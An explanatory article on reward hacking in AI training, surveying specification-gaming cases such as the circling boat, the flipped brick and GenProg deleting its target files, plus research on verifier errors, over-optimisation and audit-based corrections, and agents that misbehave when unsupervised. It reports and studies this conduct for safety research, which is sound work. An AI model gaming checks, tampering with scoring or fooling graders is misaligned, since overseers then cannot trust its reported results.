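# Reward hacking and the difficulty of writing verification rules that AI agents cannot game

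## What reward hacking is, and how an agent's work is checked

Reward hacking is behaviour by which an AI system raises its score on a measure of success while failing, or even harming, the task that the measure stands for. The term comes from reinforcement learning, a training method in which a program (the agent) tries actions, receives a number after them (the reward), and gradually shifts towards the actions that brought high numbers. The person who sets up the training has a task in mind, but the training algorithm has access only to a formula or other procedure that returns a number. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that the agent optimises the reward as implemented, whatever the designer intended.

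An agent's policy is a function that takes the current situation and returns an action, or a probability for each possible action. The intended task is what the person who set the task wanted done, whether or not anyone wrote it down. The proxy is a measurable quantity used in place of the intended task, such as points in a game or the number of tests a program passes. Training raises the proxy, and performance on the intended task improves only to the extent that the two rise together.

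*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) listed reward hacking among five practical research problems and illustrated it with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess can close its eyes, and one rewarded for each mess it cleans up can make more messes. Reward hacking is nearly synonymous with specification gaming, which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues defined in *Specification gaming* (2020) as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. The term "specification gaming" suits cases where the written objective itself is flawed.

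### The boat, the brick and the falling creatures

The best-known real case comes from CoastRunners, a video game in which the player races a boat round a course. Most people understand that the aim is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress round the course. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who described the case in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), had assumed that the score would reflect how well the agent raced. Instead, the agent they trained found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just after they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

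The rule left out finishing the race. The same scoring had been good enough for people, because they already understand what a race is and would mostly try to complete the course however points were awarded.

In the block-stacking case, Popov and colleagues wrote the reward themselves (*Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, 2017). They wanted a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. A single reward for a finished stack taught the agent nothing, since random movements almost never produce a stack. So they added smaller rewards along the way, a technique called reward shaping. The agent received 0.125 for bringing its fingers close to the brick, 0.25 for grasping it, and 1 for stacking it. The brick counted as grasped if it was at least 3 cm above the table, which they described as "only possible if the arm is holding the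 brick".

That holds only if the program measures from the right place. While designing these rewards, Popov and colleagues found an agent flipping the brick over instead of picking it up, because the program calculated the height from the wrong reference point. Krakovna and colleagues identify that point as the bottom face of the brick, which is in the air when the brick lies upside down. According to a reply in the forum discussion of *Specification gaming*, the reward was a fixed bonus for any height above 3 cm, so flipping the brick was an easy way to collect it. The rule did not require the brick to be in the hand and the right way up. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a fuller rule would also require the top face to be above the bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the other brick, and it is easy to forget one of these conditions. Another agent in the same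 project grasped the brick but did not stack it, because it would have stopped receiving the grasping reward before the stacking reward arrived.

Reward hacking does not require reinforcement learning. In digital evolution, a program scores a population of candidate designs with a "fitness function", breeds from the high scorers, and repeats. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand stories from people who do this. One concerns Karl Sims, who in 1994 evolved creatures made of connected blocks in a simulated world with gravity and friction. He hoped they would walk or crawl. A creature's fitness was its average ground velocity over a life of ten simulated seconds, and the creatures evolved to be tall and rigid and to fall over, with some adding a somersault to keep their speed up. The rule didn't specify how a creature should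 gain speed, so Sims had to let each one settle before the measurement began.

Krcah, building on that work, wanted creatures that jump and tried two scoring rules. He first scored the greatest height that a creature's centre of gravity reached, and some creatures became tall towers that did not move. He then scored the greatest distance between the ground and whichever block had been lowest at the start, which seems to rule out towers. Some of the new creatures, made of a few heavy blocks on a long thin pole, improved their scores nearly tenfold. They kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and toppled head first, which swung the foot, the block that had started lowest, up into the air.

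All of these rules were objective. They measured points, height in centimetres and average velocity, none of which required judgment, and a program applied each rule the same way every time. A hard rule makes it clear whether an output passes, but the rule itself can still be the wrong one, so hardness alone does not prevent reward hacking.

Lehman and colleagues chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions, looking for good ones, and Krakovna and colleagues had gathered around 60 examples. These are collections of surprises, so they show that agents game many kinds of rule, but not how often. They also include plenty of cases where somebody patched the rule and then got what they wanted, as Sims eventually did with his walkers.

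Amodei and colleagues argued that bad objectives grow out of general causes, and rejected the view that they are individual designers' blunders, to be fixed by taking more care. An agent often sees only part of what it should change, as with the robot that can close its eyes. A large system has more places for an exploitable bug. Some measures reinforce themselves. If an advertising system shows popular adverts in larger type, they become more popular still, and clicks stop being evidence of which adverts are useful. Krcah's second attempt fits this explanation better than it fits carelessness, because he knew about the towers and wrote a rule against them, but still got a result he had not thought of.

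### When a proxy is safe to raise

A rule can leave things out and do no harm, so incompleteness by itself is not the trouble. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made this exact. Write J(π) for the total reward that a policy π can expect. A proxy and the true reward are hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

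In words, somewhere there is a change of behaviour that the proxy counts as an improvement and that makes things worse.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room has a true value of 1. If the owner rewards only the attic and the bedroom, this proxy reward is unhackable. The robot has no reason to clean the kitchen, but it cannot raise its score by doing something with lower true value. If the owner rewards only the attic, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although their true values are 1 and 2. Coarse rounding can also make a reward hackable. If the rooms are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a flat reward of 1 per room is safe. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the flat reward is hackable, since cleaning the attic and bedroom scores 2 against the kitchen's 1 but is worth only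 2.5 against the kitchen's 3. Roughly, leaving details out of a reward is harmless as long as together they do not outweigh any single detail that is kept.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that this standard is strict. A proxy fails it if any harmful improvement exists, however unlikely training is to reach it. A hackable proxy may still work well under light use.

Goodhart's law describes what happens when people rely heavily on a measure. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, an adviser to the Bank of England who was writing about monetary policy in 1975. The familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who restated the law in 1997, following Keith Hoskin (McIntyre 2000). Amodei and colleagues apply the law to their example of an office-cleaning robot. Normally, a robot that cleans more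 uses more bleach, so bleach consumption is a fair measure of cleaning. Once the robot is rewarded for using bleach, it can earn the reward by pouring bleach down the drain.

### How people check a language-model agent

A language-model agent is a model that works in a loop with tools: it reads files, runs commands, sends requests, looks at the results and carries on. Somebody then has to decide whether the work is acceptable. The procedure that accepts, rejects or scores the work is a check. It has two parts, a criterion and a grader that applies it. (Many papers use the word "verifier", sometimes for the grader and sometimes for the whole arrangement.)

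Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a practical guide to testing agents, distinguishes the transcript (the record of everything the agent wrote and did) from the outcome (the state of the world afterwards). A flight-booking agent may end its transcript by saying that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. A grader that reads only that message can pass an agent that booked nothing.

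Anthropic sorts graders into three kinds:

| Grader | How it works | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Compares text, runs tests, inspects a database or file | Fast, cheap, same result every time | Rejects valid work in an unexpected form; little nuance |
| Judge model | A language model reads the work and returns a verdict | Copes with open-ended work; scales | Verdicts vary between runs; needs calibration against people |
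| Person | An expert or a paid rater reads the work | Closest to what users would think | Slow and expensive |

The guide recommends code wherever possible, judge models where code cannot do the job, and people sparingly, largely to keep the judge models honest.

The choice of grader is separate from the choice of criterion. A soft criterion, such as "looks professional" or "is a thorough summary", needs an overall judgement. A hard rule, or objective rule, is one that a program, or any two competent people, would apply with the same result. Anthropic uses nearly the same test for a well-made task: two experts in the field, working independently, should reach the same verdict. A person or a judge model can also apply a hard rule, such as "is there a signature on the last page?" A program can only approximate a soft criterion by measuring something else, which then becomes the real criterion.

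A check can make two kinds of error. An accepted error is an output that passes the check but fails the intended task, like the flipped brick. A wrongful rejection is an output that does the intended task but fails the check. The hacked share is the fraction of accepted outputs that are accepted errors, including honest mistakes. Suppose an agent submits 100 outputs, 60 of which do the task, and the check accepts 54 of those 60 and 6 of the other 40. There are 6 wrongful rejections and 6 accepted errors, so the hacked share is 6 in 60, or 10 percent. The hacked share depends on the agent as well as on the check. If only 20 of the 100 outputs do the task, a check with the same error rates accepts 18 good outputs and 12 bad ones, and the hacked share is 40 percent.

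Graders' rejections of correct work get less attention than their acceptance of wrong work, but they are common and can change scores substantially. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42 percent when Anthropic first ran it on CORE-Bench, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks). A researcher then found that the grader was marking "96.12" wrong because it expected "96.124991…", that some tasks were ambiguous, and that others involved randomness and could not be reproduced exactly. After repairs the score was 95 percent, though some of that gain came from giving the model a less restrictive software set-up. In another benchmark, a task told the agent to write a script but didn't say where to save it, and the tests then looked for it at one particular path.

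In a third case, METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, found that some tasks in its own test set asked agents to reach a stated score, but the grading required them to exceed it. As a result, models that followed the instruction lost marks and did worse than models that ignored the stated goal.

Reducing one kind of error tends to increase the other. A rule that accepts "96.12" needs a tolerance, and any tolerance also accepts some answers that are close but wrong. It is also not always clear which kind of error has occurred. On a benchmark that simulates airline customer service, Opus 4.5 used a loophole in the airline's policy to get the customer a better result than the test's designers had foreseen, and the check marked it as a failure. Anthropic regards the solution as better for the user, which makes this a wrongful rejection, but an airline might well call it gaming.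 Krakovna and colleagues describe a spectrum with the flipped brick at one end and, at the other, Move 37, the move by the Go program AlphaGo that astonished human experts and helped win the match. They say that nobody has an objective way to tell the two kinds of surprising solution apart. Whether a solution counts as gaming depends on the intended task, and sometimes on whose intention is used to judge it.

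### How a check shapes behaviour

A check that only recorded scores in a drawer would do little damage. In practice it shapes what agents do by three routes.

Developers train the agent on the check's score. Each time the check accepts an output, training makes similar outputs more likely, even if the output was wrong, so errors that were rare at first can become frequent.

Developers and users also use checks to select outputs, which doesn't change the model. They might generate ten outputs and keep one that passes, or let the agent run the tests and revise its work until they pass. A standard measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which rises with every extra attempt. But success means passing the check, so extra attempts also give a faulty output more chances to get through.

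Finally, an agent may know about the check and aim to pass it. The instructions may mention that tests will decide the result, or the test file may be in the agent's working folder. The agent can then game the check on its first attempt, without any training on the task. The boat agent had no notion of a scorer separate from the game, but language models can reason about how someone will evaluate them. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the change in the nature of reward hacking since the boat and brick examples to this ability.

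Training on a check comes in two main forms. Human-feedback training grew out of work by Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They showed people pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour, asked which was better, and trained the agent from the answers without giving it access to any written reward function. The people had to give feedback on less than 1 percent of the agent's interactions, and about an hour of human time was enough to teach some new behaviours. For language models, the pairs are pairs of responses to the same request. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict which response people prefer, and training then adjusts the language model to maximise

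E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where r(x, y) is the reward model's score for response y to request x, and E denotes the average over requests and responses. KL measures how far the model's distribution over responses, π, has drifted from that of the model before training, π_ref, and β sets the price of drifting. In a variant, a judge model supplies the preferences in place of people.

A reward model is attractive because nobody has to write the rule down. Recognising a good result is often easier than specifying one, and a little feedback might well have stopped the boat from going in circles. But the reward model is still a proxy. It reduces many people's varied judgements to one number, and Wang and colleagues describe how training then favours easily produced features that previously went along with approval, such as an authoritative tone or neat formatting. If a judge model replaces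 the people, the language model can learn that judge's weaknesses instead.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses a fixed program instead of a learned judge to verify responses. *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the name, keeps the formula above but replaces the reward model's score r(x, y) with the program's result, v(x, y). RLVR suits tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics with known answers, code with tests, formal proofs, questions whose answers are in a database, and games with a winner. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual argument for RLVR, which is that without a reward model there are no reward-model errors to exploit, and the only remaining failure is an incorrect solution that passes verification.

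That is true, but the failure seen in the boat, brick and creature examples can still occur, because the reward in each of them was also a fixed program. Wang and colleagues add that verifiable rewards are narrow. A checker that looks only at the final answer gives the same reward to a sound derivation and to a lucky guess with invented reasoning. RLVR removes one troublesome source of error, the learned imitation of human taste, but how much this helps depends on how closely v(x, y) matches the task.

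### Criterion, grader, check

An agent can get past a check without doing the work in several ways, and they call for different repairs.

An agent can game the criterion. GenProg, a program that repairs faulty software by digital evolution, scored its candidate repairs by the number of tests they passed. Lehman and colleagues recount that researchers gave it a broken sorting program and tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list, which is never out of order. A grader that applied this criterion perfectly would still have accepted the repair, so only a better criterion could help.

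An agent can mislead the grader. In one experiment with human feedback, a simulated hand was supposed to grasp an object. The agent learned to hover the hand between the camera and the object, so that it appeared to be grasping the object to the person watching the video. The criterion was fine, and anyone who could see the scene from the side would have applied it correctly. A second camera or a more careful grader would fix the problem.

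An agent can also interfere with the check itself, by altering the tests, the stored answers or the program that computes the score. In another GenProg experiment, fitness depended on how closely a program's output matched target files on disk. One candidate deleted the files, and because there was nothing left to compare, the scoring function gave perfect scores to that candidate and all the others. The remedy is to put the files where candidates cannot access them. Defining "matches the target" more carefully would not have helped.

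These categories are not perfectly distinct. Researchers often call interference reward tampering, and Skalse and colleagues treat it as a special case of reward hacking, since a reward function could in principle forbid tampering if its effects appear in the function's inputs. On that view, deleting a file is one more action that the criterion did not rule out. Wang and colleagues divide reward hacking more finely, into exploitation of surface features, of shortcuts in reasoning, of the evaluator and of the environment. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations of language models fail, warns against pooling the mechanisms into a single rate of reward hacking. A rate that combined the two GenProg cases, for example, would not show the people responsible whether to rewrite a test or lock a folder.

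## How training and selection amplify the errors of a check

A check's error rate on one batch of outputs may not hold for other batches. When developers use the check to select outputs or to train the model that produces them, the mix of outputs changes, including the share that are hacked. A flaw that let through 1 output in 100 during testing can later account for most of the outputs the check accepts, even if the check stays the same.

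### Retrying until something passes

Selection is a simpler case than training because the model stays the same. Suppose an agent gets a hard task right in 0.1 percent of its attempts and produces a wrong answer that passes the check in another 1 percent. Out of 100,000 attempts, 100 are right and 1,000 are wrong but pass, so about 91 percent of the passing answers are wrong. On an easy task that the agent gets right half the time, if 1 percent of attempts are again wrong but pass, only about 2 percent of the passing answers are wrong.

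If the agent keeps trying until an output passes the check, that output is right about 9 percent of the time, no matter how many attempts it took. The success rate still looks excellent, because the chance that at least one of 500 attempts passes is 99.6 percent. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) cites a 2024 analysis by Stroebl and colleagues, which found the same problem in tests of code. Wrong solutions that pass the tests limit the accuracy that retrying can reach, however much computing is used.

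The hacked share on this task would fall to 10 percent only if accepted errors fell to about 1 attempt in 9,000. Establishing a rate that low with 95 percent confidence would mean examining about 27,000 attempts and finding no accepted errors. A pass after ninety failures is also weaker evidence of a correct solution than a pass on the second try, because a long run of failures suggests that the agent rarely gets this task right. The calculation assumes that accepted errors are as common on hard tasks as on easy ones, and whether that holds will vary from check to check.

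### Over-optimisation before RLVR

A check that returns a score allows a finer kind of selection called best-of-n, which generates n outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how real quality changes as this selection, or training on the same score, gets more intense. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They had the gold model label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels. They then optimised language models against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

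Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the original. The gold score R followed these curves:

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

Here α and β are constants fitted to the results. Both curves start at zero, rise and then fall. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks where log d = α/β − 1. The proxy score keeps rising past both peaks, so someone who watches only the proxy can't tell when to stop.

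For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which grows slowly. Keeping the best of 1,000 outputs gives a d of about 2.4, and keeping the best of 60,000 gives about 3.2. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from results up to n = 1,000, then tested its predictions up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more labels gave better gold scores, but a KL penalty of the kind used in human-feedback training did not. The penalty made training stop earlier along the same curve, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

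Because the gold score fell, the proxies must have overrated particular kinds of output, as well as containing any random noise, and optimisation must have favoured those outputs. If the only error had been independent, well-behaved noise, picking high scorers would still have raised the gold score, though by less than the proxy score suggested. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later reported that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train directly on preference pairs, with no separate reward model.

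In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) varied the capability of agents by training neural networks of different sizes on nine faulty rewards. The rewards covered four simulated settings (road traffic, a pandemic, blood glucose control and the Atari game Riverraid). In one traffic case, they wanted a short average journey time but rewarded high average speed. Agents with small networks merged their car onto the motorway, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Agents with larger networks kept the car stopped on the slip road. This raised the average speed because the many cars on the motorway no longer had to slow down, but the stopped car never completed its journey.

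The true reward fell in five of the nine cases. In four of those it fell abruptly at a particular network size, so results from smaller agents were little help in predicting the drop. It did not fall in the other four cases. In Riverraid, for instance, agents rewarded for surviving without shooting also scored well in the actual game, although some found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level. In most cases the proxy and the true reward were strongly correlated, so checking the correlation beforehand would not have revealed the problem.

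Gao and colleagues found no such effect of size, though they compared only two sizes. Their models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached the peak gold score at almost the same KL divergence and showed almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. The results may also differ because a small language model can find the flaws in a learned reward model as well as a large one can, whereas only the larger networks learned to stop on the slip road.

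### When reward rises and correct work falls

These experiments used rewards on a sliding scale, but RLVR often uses pass-or-fail rewards. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) worked out when training with pass-or-fail rewards starts to amplify a check's errors. They sort a model's outputs into correct work, accepted errors and rejected outputs, and assume that the check never rejects correct work. If p is the acceptance rate and q is the hacked share, meaning the fraction of accepted outputs that are errors, then correct work makes up p(1 − q) of all outputs and accepted errors make up pq. A pass earns 1 and a fail earns 0, so the average reward is p, whatever q is.

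Suppose that 20 percent of a model's outputs are correct, and that the check accepts all of these plus errors that make up another 5 percent of outputs. Then p, the share of outputs accepted, is 25 percent, and q, the share of accepted outputs that are wrong, is 20 percent. If training raises p to 90 percent and q to 80 percent, correct work falls to 0.9 × 0.2, or 18 percent of outputs, although the reward has more than tripled.

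A rising hacked share does not always mean less correct work. If q had reached only 50 percent in this example, correct work would have more than doubled, to 45 percent. With p at 90 percent, q has to pass about 78 percent before the model does worse than it did untrained. In general, correct work changes at the rate

(1 − q) · (growth of p) − p · (growth of q).

The first product is the correct work gained because more outputs pass, and the second is the correct work lost because a larger share of the passing outputs are wrong. Reward hacking, as Skalse and colleagues define it, occurs during the run if and only if the loss exceeds the gain at some moment. Moya and colleagues prove this for gradient flow, an idealised form of training in which the model's parameters move smoothly in whatever direction raises p fastest.

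### What drives the hacked share

Correct work and accepted errors earn the same reward, so one might expect training to leave their proportions alone. It doesn't, because all outputs depend on the same parameters, and making one output more likely changes the chances of others. For each group of outputs there is a gradient, a vector that points in the direction of parameter change that raises the logarithm of the group's probability fastest. Call these vectors s_G for correct work, s_H for accepted errors and s_N for rejected outputs. The logarithm of the odds of an accepted error, log(q/(1 − q)), then changes at the rate

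p(1 − p) [ (s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² ].

The hacked share grows when the bracket is positive. Moya and colleagues call the term with q in front the hack bias, and it is never negative. Accepted errors contribute to each update in proportion to their share of what passes the check, so training pushes harder towards such errors as they become more common.

The other term, correctness-to-hack leakage, can be positive or negative. It is positive when the change that favours correct work over rejected outputs also favours accepted errors over correct work. For example, if a check reads only the last line of an answer, training teaches the model to get that line right. If copying a hint does that more reliably than solving the problem, training favours copied answers over solved ones. Negative leakage counteracts the hack bias and, if large enough, shrinks the hacked share.

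In the simplest case, with one task, three possible outputs and a separate parameter for each, the rate is (1 − p) times the difference between accepted errors and correct work, so whichever is already more common grows relative to the other. A model that started with 20 percent correct work and 5 percent accepted errors would therefore improve, and its hacked share would never climb to 80 percent. It could reach that level only if shared parameters happened to favour the errors.

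Moya and colleagues simulated such sharing with eight tasks and a policy that picked outputs by their features. Each task had 16 possible outputs in each of the three groups, and two thirds of outputs passed at the start. With an initial hacked share of 10 percent, correct work increased throughout. With 30 percent it increased and then declined, and with 50 percent it declined from the beginning. The formula puts the initial threshold for growth of q at 25 percent in this setup. They then kept the initial hacked share at 30 percent and changed only the features of the rejected outputs. Correct work rose throughout in one run, rose and later fell in another, and began to fall almost at once in the third. All three runs started with the same error rate, so nobody could have used it to predict in which runs correct work would fall.

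They also tested a real language model, the small Qwen2-0.5B. The model had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits from a table, giving a 12-digit answer, but the check tested only the last pair. Each prompt contained a hint with the right last pair and a wrong beginning, so a model that copied the hint passed without doing the work. They trained the model with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common RLVR algorithm that samples several outputs for each prompt and makes those with above-average reward more likely. After 20 rounds, the acceptance rate had risen from 69.5 to 99.4 percent, while correct work had dropped from 30.5 to 2.2 percent.

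The experiment's setup somewhat favoured the decline. Moya and colleagues had deliberately taught the model to copy hints, and more than half of the outputs that passed the check were already wrong when reinforcement learning began. The experiment shows that the decline can happen in ordinary training with sampled outputs, as well as in the idealised mathematics, but it does not show how often this happens without such a setup.

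### Why the training log cannot raise the alarm

Moya and colleagues prove that, without other knowledge of the task, no method can guarantee detecting the decline from the training data. Suppose that in one world every accepted output is correct, and in another some are wrong. The same check returns the same verdicts in both worlds, so training makes the same updates and leaves the same log, including every prompt, output, reward and gradient. A monitor that uses only the log must therefore give the same answer in both worlds, and that answer is wrong in one of them.

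Knowing that some accepted outputs are wrong does not help. In a third possible world, the labels of all accepted outputs are swapped, so correct outputs become errors and errors become correct, but the log is the same. Any adjustment that reduces accepted errors in one world reduces correct work in the world with the labels swapped, so no adjustment based on the log alone is guaranteed to remove errors and spare correct work. A KL penalty has the same limitation because it restricts how far the rate of accepted errors can move from its starting point, but not in which direction.

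The proof excludes a general-purpose alarm that is guaranteed to work without any knowledge of the task beyond the check's verdicts. The log also contains the outputs, so a person who understands the digit table can read one and see whether it is wrong. Moya and colleagues note that knowing what the task requires rules out some of the possible worlds.

### Auditing some of what passes

They propose auditing a few accepted outputs to find out whether each is really correct. The training program uses the errors found to estimate which parameter change would make accepted errors more common, then adjusts the parameters in the opposite direction. This can backfire, because the same adjustment may also make correct work less common.

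Projected audit correction therefore removes the part of the push that would change the acceptance rate. Acceptance then grows as it would have without the correction, and any probability that the correction takes from accepted errors must go to correct work. If the program audits each accepted output with probability ρ, it weights each error it finds by 1/ρ so that the estimate is right on average.

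For the digit task, the results after 20 rounds were as follows, averaged over five runs.

| Training | Accepted outputs audited | Outputs accepted | Outputs correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 69.5% | 30.5% |
| GRPO with the faulty check | none | 99.4% | 2.2% |
| With projected correction | all | 98.9% | 97.2% |
| With projected correction | half | 99.1% | 93.9% |
| With projected correction | a quarter | 99.5% | 95.2% |
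| With unprojected correction | all | 99.7% | 98.4% |
| With unprojected correction | half | 99.1% | 97.2% |
| With unprojected correction | a quarter | 99.5% | 96.1% |

The audits made nearly all the difference, and the projection only made the method work sooner. With full auditing, 85.0 percent of the work on a set of practice prompts was correct after five rounds with the projection, compared with 65.6 percent without it. By the end, the version without the projection did at least as well.

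The method's guarantee assumes that the grader stays fixed during training and never rejects correct answers. If it does reject some, the model can stop producing them, and total correct work can fall even as accepted errors fall. The guarantee also assumes that the audits are accurate, cover all the accepted errors the model produces, and keep pushing the model strongly enough as it changes. Partial audits can still work if they push in the right direction, as they did here.

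The other difficulty is the effort that audits require. At the lowest setting, projected correction used 72 audits in a run of only 320 outputs. Those audits took no effort because a program had the right answers. On real work, an audit requires an expert's time or a slower and better check, which has errors of its own. If an accurate check were easy to run, the developer would train on it instead.

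### Which errors training can find

Not every kind of error grows like this. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses a grader that errs at random, so the same wrong output may pass once and fail the next time. If the grader is more likely to accept correct work than wrong work, wrong answers die out during training. If it is equally likely to accept either, the model learns nothing, and if it is more likely to accept wrong work, wrong answers take over.

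*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grading errors in RLVR, concludes that the structure of an error matters more than its rate, and that the dangerous errors are the ones a model can learn to trigger. It reports that one model with 7 billion parameters reached 72.0 percent on a mathematics benchmark after training with the rewards reversed for 40 percent of the questions, compared with 75.9 percent after training with clean rewards. Another model collapsed when 30 percent were reversed, so this tolerance varies.

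Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, demonstrated this by breaking a perfect grader for sums with decimals in controlled ways. One version passed any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to open with it and still did the arithmetic mostly correctly, though accuracy levelled off early. When the word was "python", the model began writing Python-like code followed by an invented result. According to Gupta and Joshi, its accuracy ended at 0.6 percent, compared with 85.6 percent under the unbroken grader. The loophole was the same in both cases, but the results differed because of the habits the model already associated with each word.

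A loophole also has to work reliably. When a trigger word produced a false pass only half of the time, the model did not learn to exploit it. But collapse could follow even when very few wrong answers passed at the start, as long as the model used the trigger often enough for training to reinforce it.

Egashira and colleagues also tried a tolerance that accepted answers close to the right one. By about step 50, nearly every wrong answer was close enough to pass, and learning stalled. When they made the tolerance lopsided so that it accepted fewer wrong answers, accuracy collapsed instead of stalling. A developer who measured only the check's error rate would have recorded this change as an improvement.

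Measurements of a check's accuracy also go out of date as the models it grades get stronger. Gupta and Joshi describe a grader without reference answers that rejected 68 percent of the wrong outputs from a weak model but only 17 percent of those from a stronger one.

### A leaky test suite that did little harm

Egashira and colleagues put their errors in by hand, while Zhang studied the errors that a real check already has. MBPP is a collection of short Python exercises with about three tests each, and these tests miss many bugs. A related project, MBPP+, supplies about 105 further tests for each exercise. Zhang trained the same model on 250 exercises under two conditions, rewarding it for passing the original tests in one and the extra tests in the other. Everything else was the same, and Zhang ran five repetitions of each condition. Before running the study, Zhang preregistered the main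 comparison and the size of difference that would count as harm.

The version with the leaky tests earned a training reward 8.37 percentage points higher, which fits the simple story that it learned to write programs that satisfy three tests and do little else. But on exercises that neither version had trained on, scored with the extra tests, it was only 0.20 points behind. The 95 percent upper bound on that gap was 0.75 points, half of the 1.5 points that Zhang had set as the limit for harm. The hacked share of the rewarded programs, measured with the extra tests, stayed at about 15 percent from the first quarter of training to the last.

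The hacked share also did not grow when Zhang repeated the training with two other model families, or when he trained those for 800 steps instead of 400, though one family had too few of the longer runs to rule out a modest rise. The untrained models already produced the same kinds of wrong answer, and Zhang concludes that the leaky tests selected existing mistakes without teaching the models to exploit anything. On the exercise where the most wrong programs passed, all 55 of them were different.

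That last detail may explain the contrast with the digit task, where copying the hint worked on every prompt, so each rewarded copy made copying more likely everywhere. Rewarding an incorrect program that passes three tests for one exercise teaches the model nothing it can use on the next. In the terms of Moya and colleagues, these errors had little in common that shared parameters could learn, though nobody has measured the bias and leakage terms for this suite.

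Zhang sampled 16 solutions per exercise from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. These counts predicted which exercises would give the most undeserved reward during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Undeserved passes made up 45.9 percent of rewarded programs on the exercises that this audit flagged and 2.1 percent on the rest. Just 18 exercises accounted for half of the undeserved passes.

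The extra tests also had faults. Zhang reviewed all 2,821 programs that had passed the original tests but failed the extra ones, and confirmed only about 48 percent as definitely wrong. Many of the others had failed because an extra test rejected correct code, used an input that the exercise did not allow, or timed out. Counting every failure on the extra tests as an error would have overstated the number of wrong programs that the original tests accepted about twofold.

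This result does not show that weak tests are safe in general. The models had between 1 and 1.5 billion parameters and the exercises were a few lines long, which leaves little room for elaborate tricks. The study could not reliably detect a loss smaller than 1.5 points. In the main model family, scores on unseen exercises with leaky tests improved 1.6 points less under the leaky reward, which looks like harm, but the second family showed a difference of similar size in the opposite direction.

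### Agents that settle for the nearest reward

The AI Safety Gridworlds are small map puzzles from 2017, each with an observed reward that the agent receives and a hidden score that measures how well it did what the designers wanted. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned these puzzles into text and used GRPO to train language models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on the observed reward.

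Boat Race is a simplified version of the CoastRunners game. The agent should do laps of a track, and it earns points for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. Models of every size learned to step back and forth over a single arrow. At the two largest sizes, the observed reward settled at about 22 and the hidden score at about 0. Completing laps would have earned nearly 50. Before training, the same models did badly on both measures and showed no such gap.

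The loop was not an especially good way to earn points. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, completed laps with no training on the puzzle, and its observed reward was 24. Çağatan and Zhao attribute the failure to a lack of exploration. The trained models could read the map well enough to find the nearest points immediately, but then they never tried a lap, so training had no laps to reinforce. Finer-grained credit for individual steps, prompts that encouraged exploration, a longer memory and an added incentive for randomness did not change this on the puzzles where the researchers tried them.

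Training worked better on other puzzles. In Absent Supervisor, the observed reward includes a penalty for taking a short cut only when a supervisor is present, while the hidden score always includes the penalty. The two smaller models took the short cut, and their hidden scores stayed near zero. In two of the three runs with 7 billion parameters, the hidden score reached about 10, against an observed reward of 25. With 14 billion parameters, it reached about 25 against 40, though the researchers ran out of budget before that run finished. Training on the faulty reward therefore improved the hidden score, more so in the larger model, but left a gap between the two measures. In Distributional Shift, where the observed reward is also the intended goal, training worked well.

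To avoid giving the answer away, the prompts did not tell the models what the goal was, and this ambiguity caused some of the trouble. When Çağatan and Zhao told the untrained Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps, its hidden score in Boat Race rose from −9 to 22, still less than half of what the "Thinking" version scored without that instruction.

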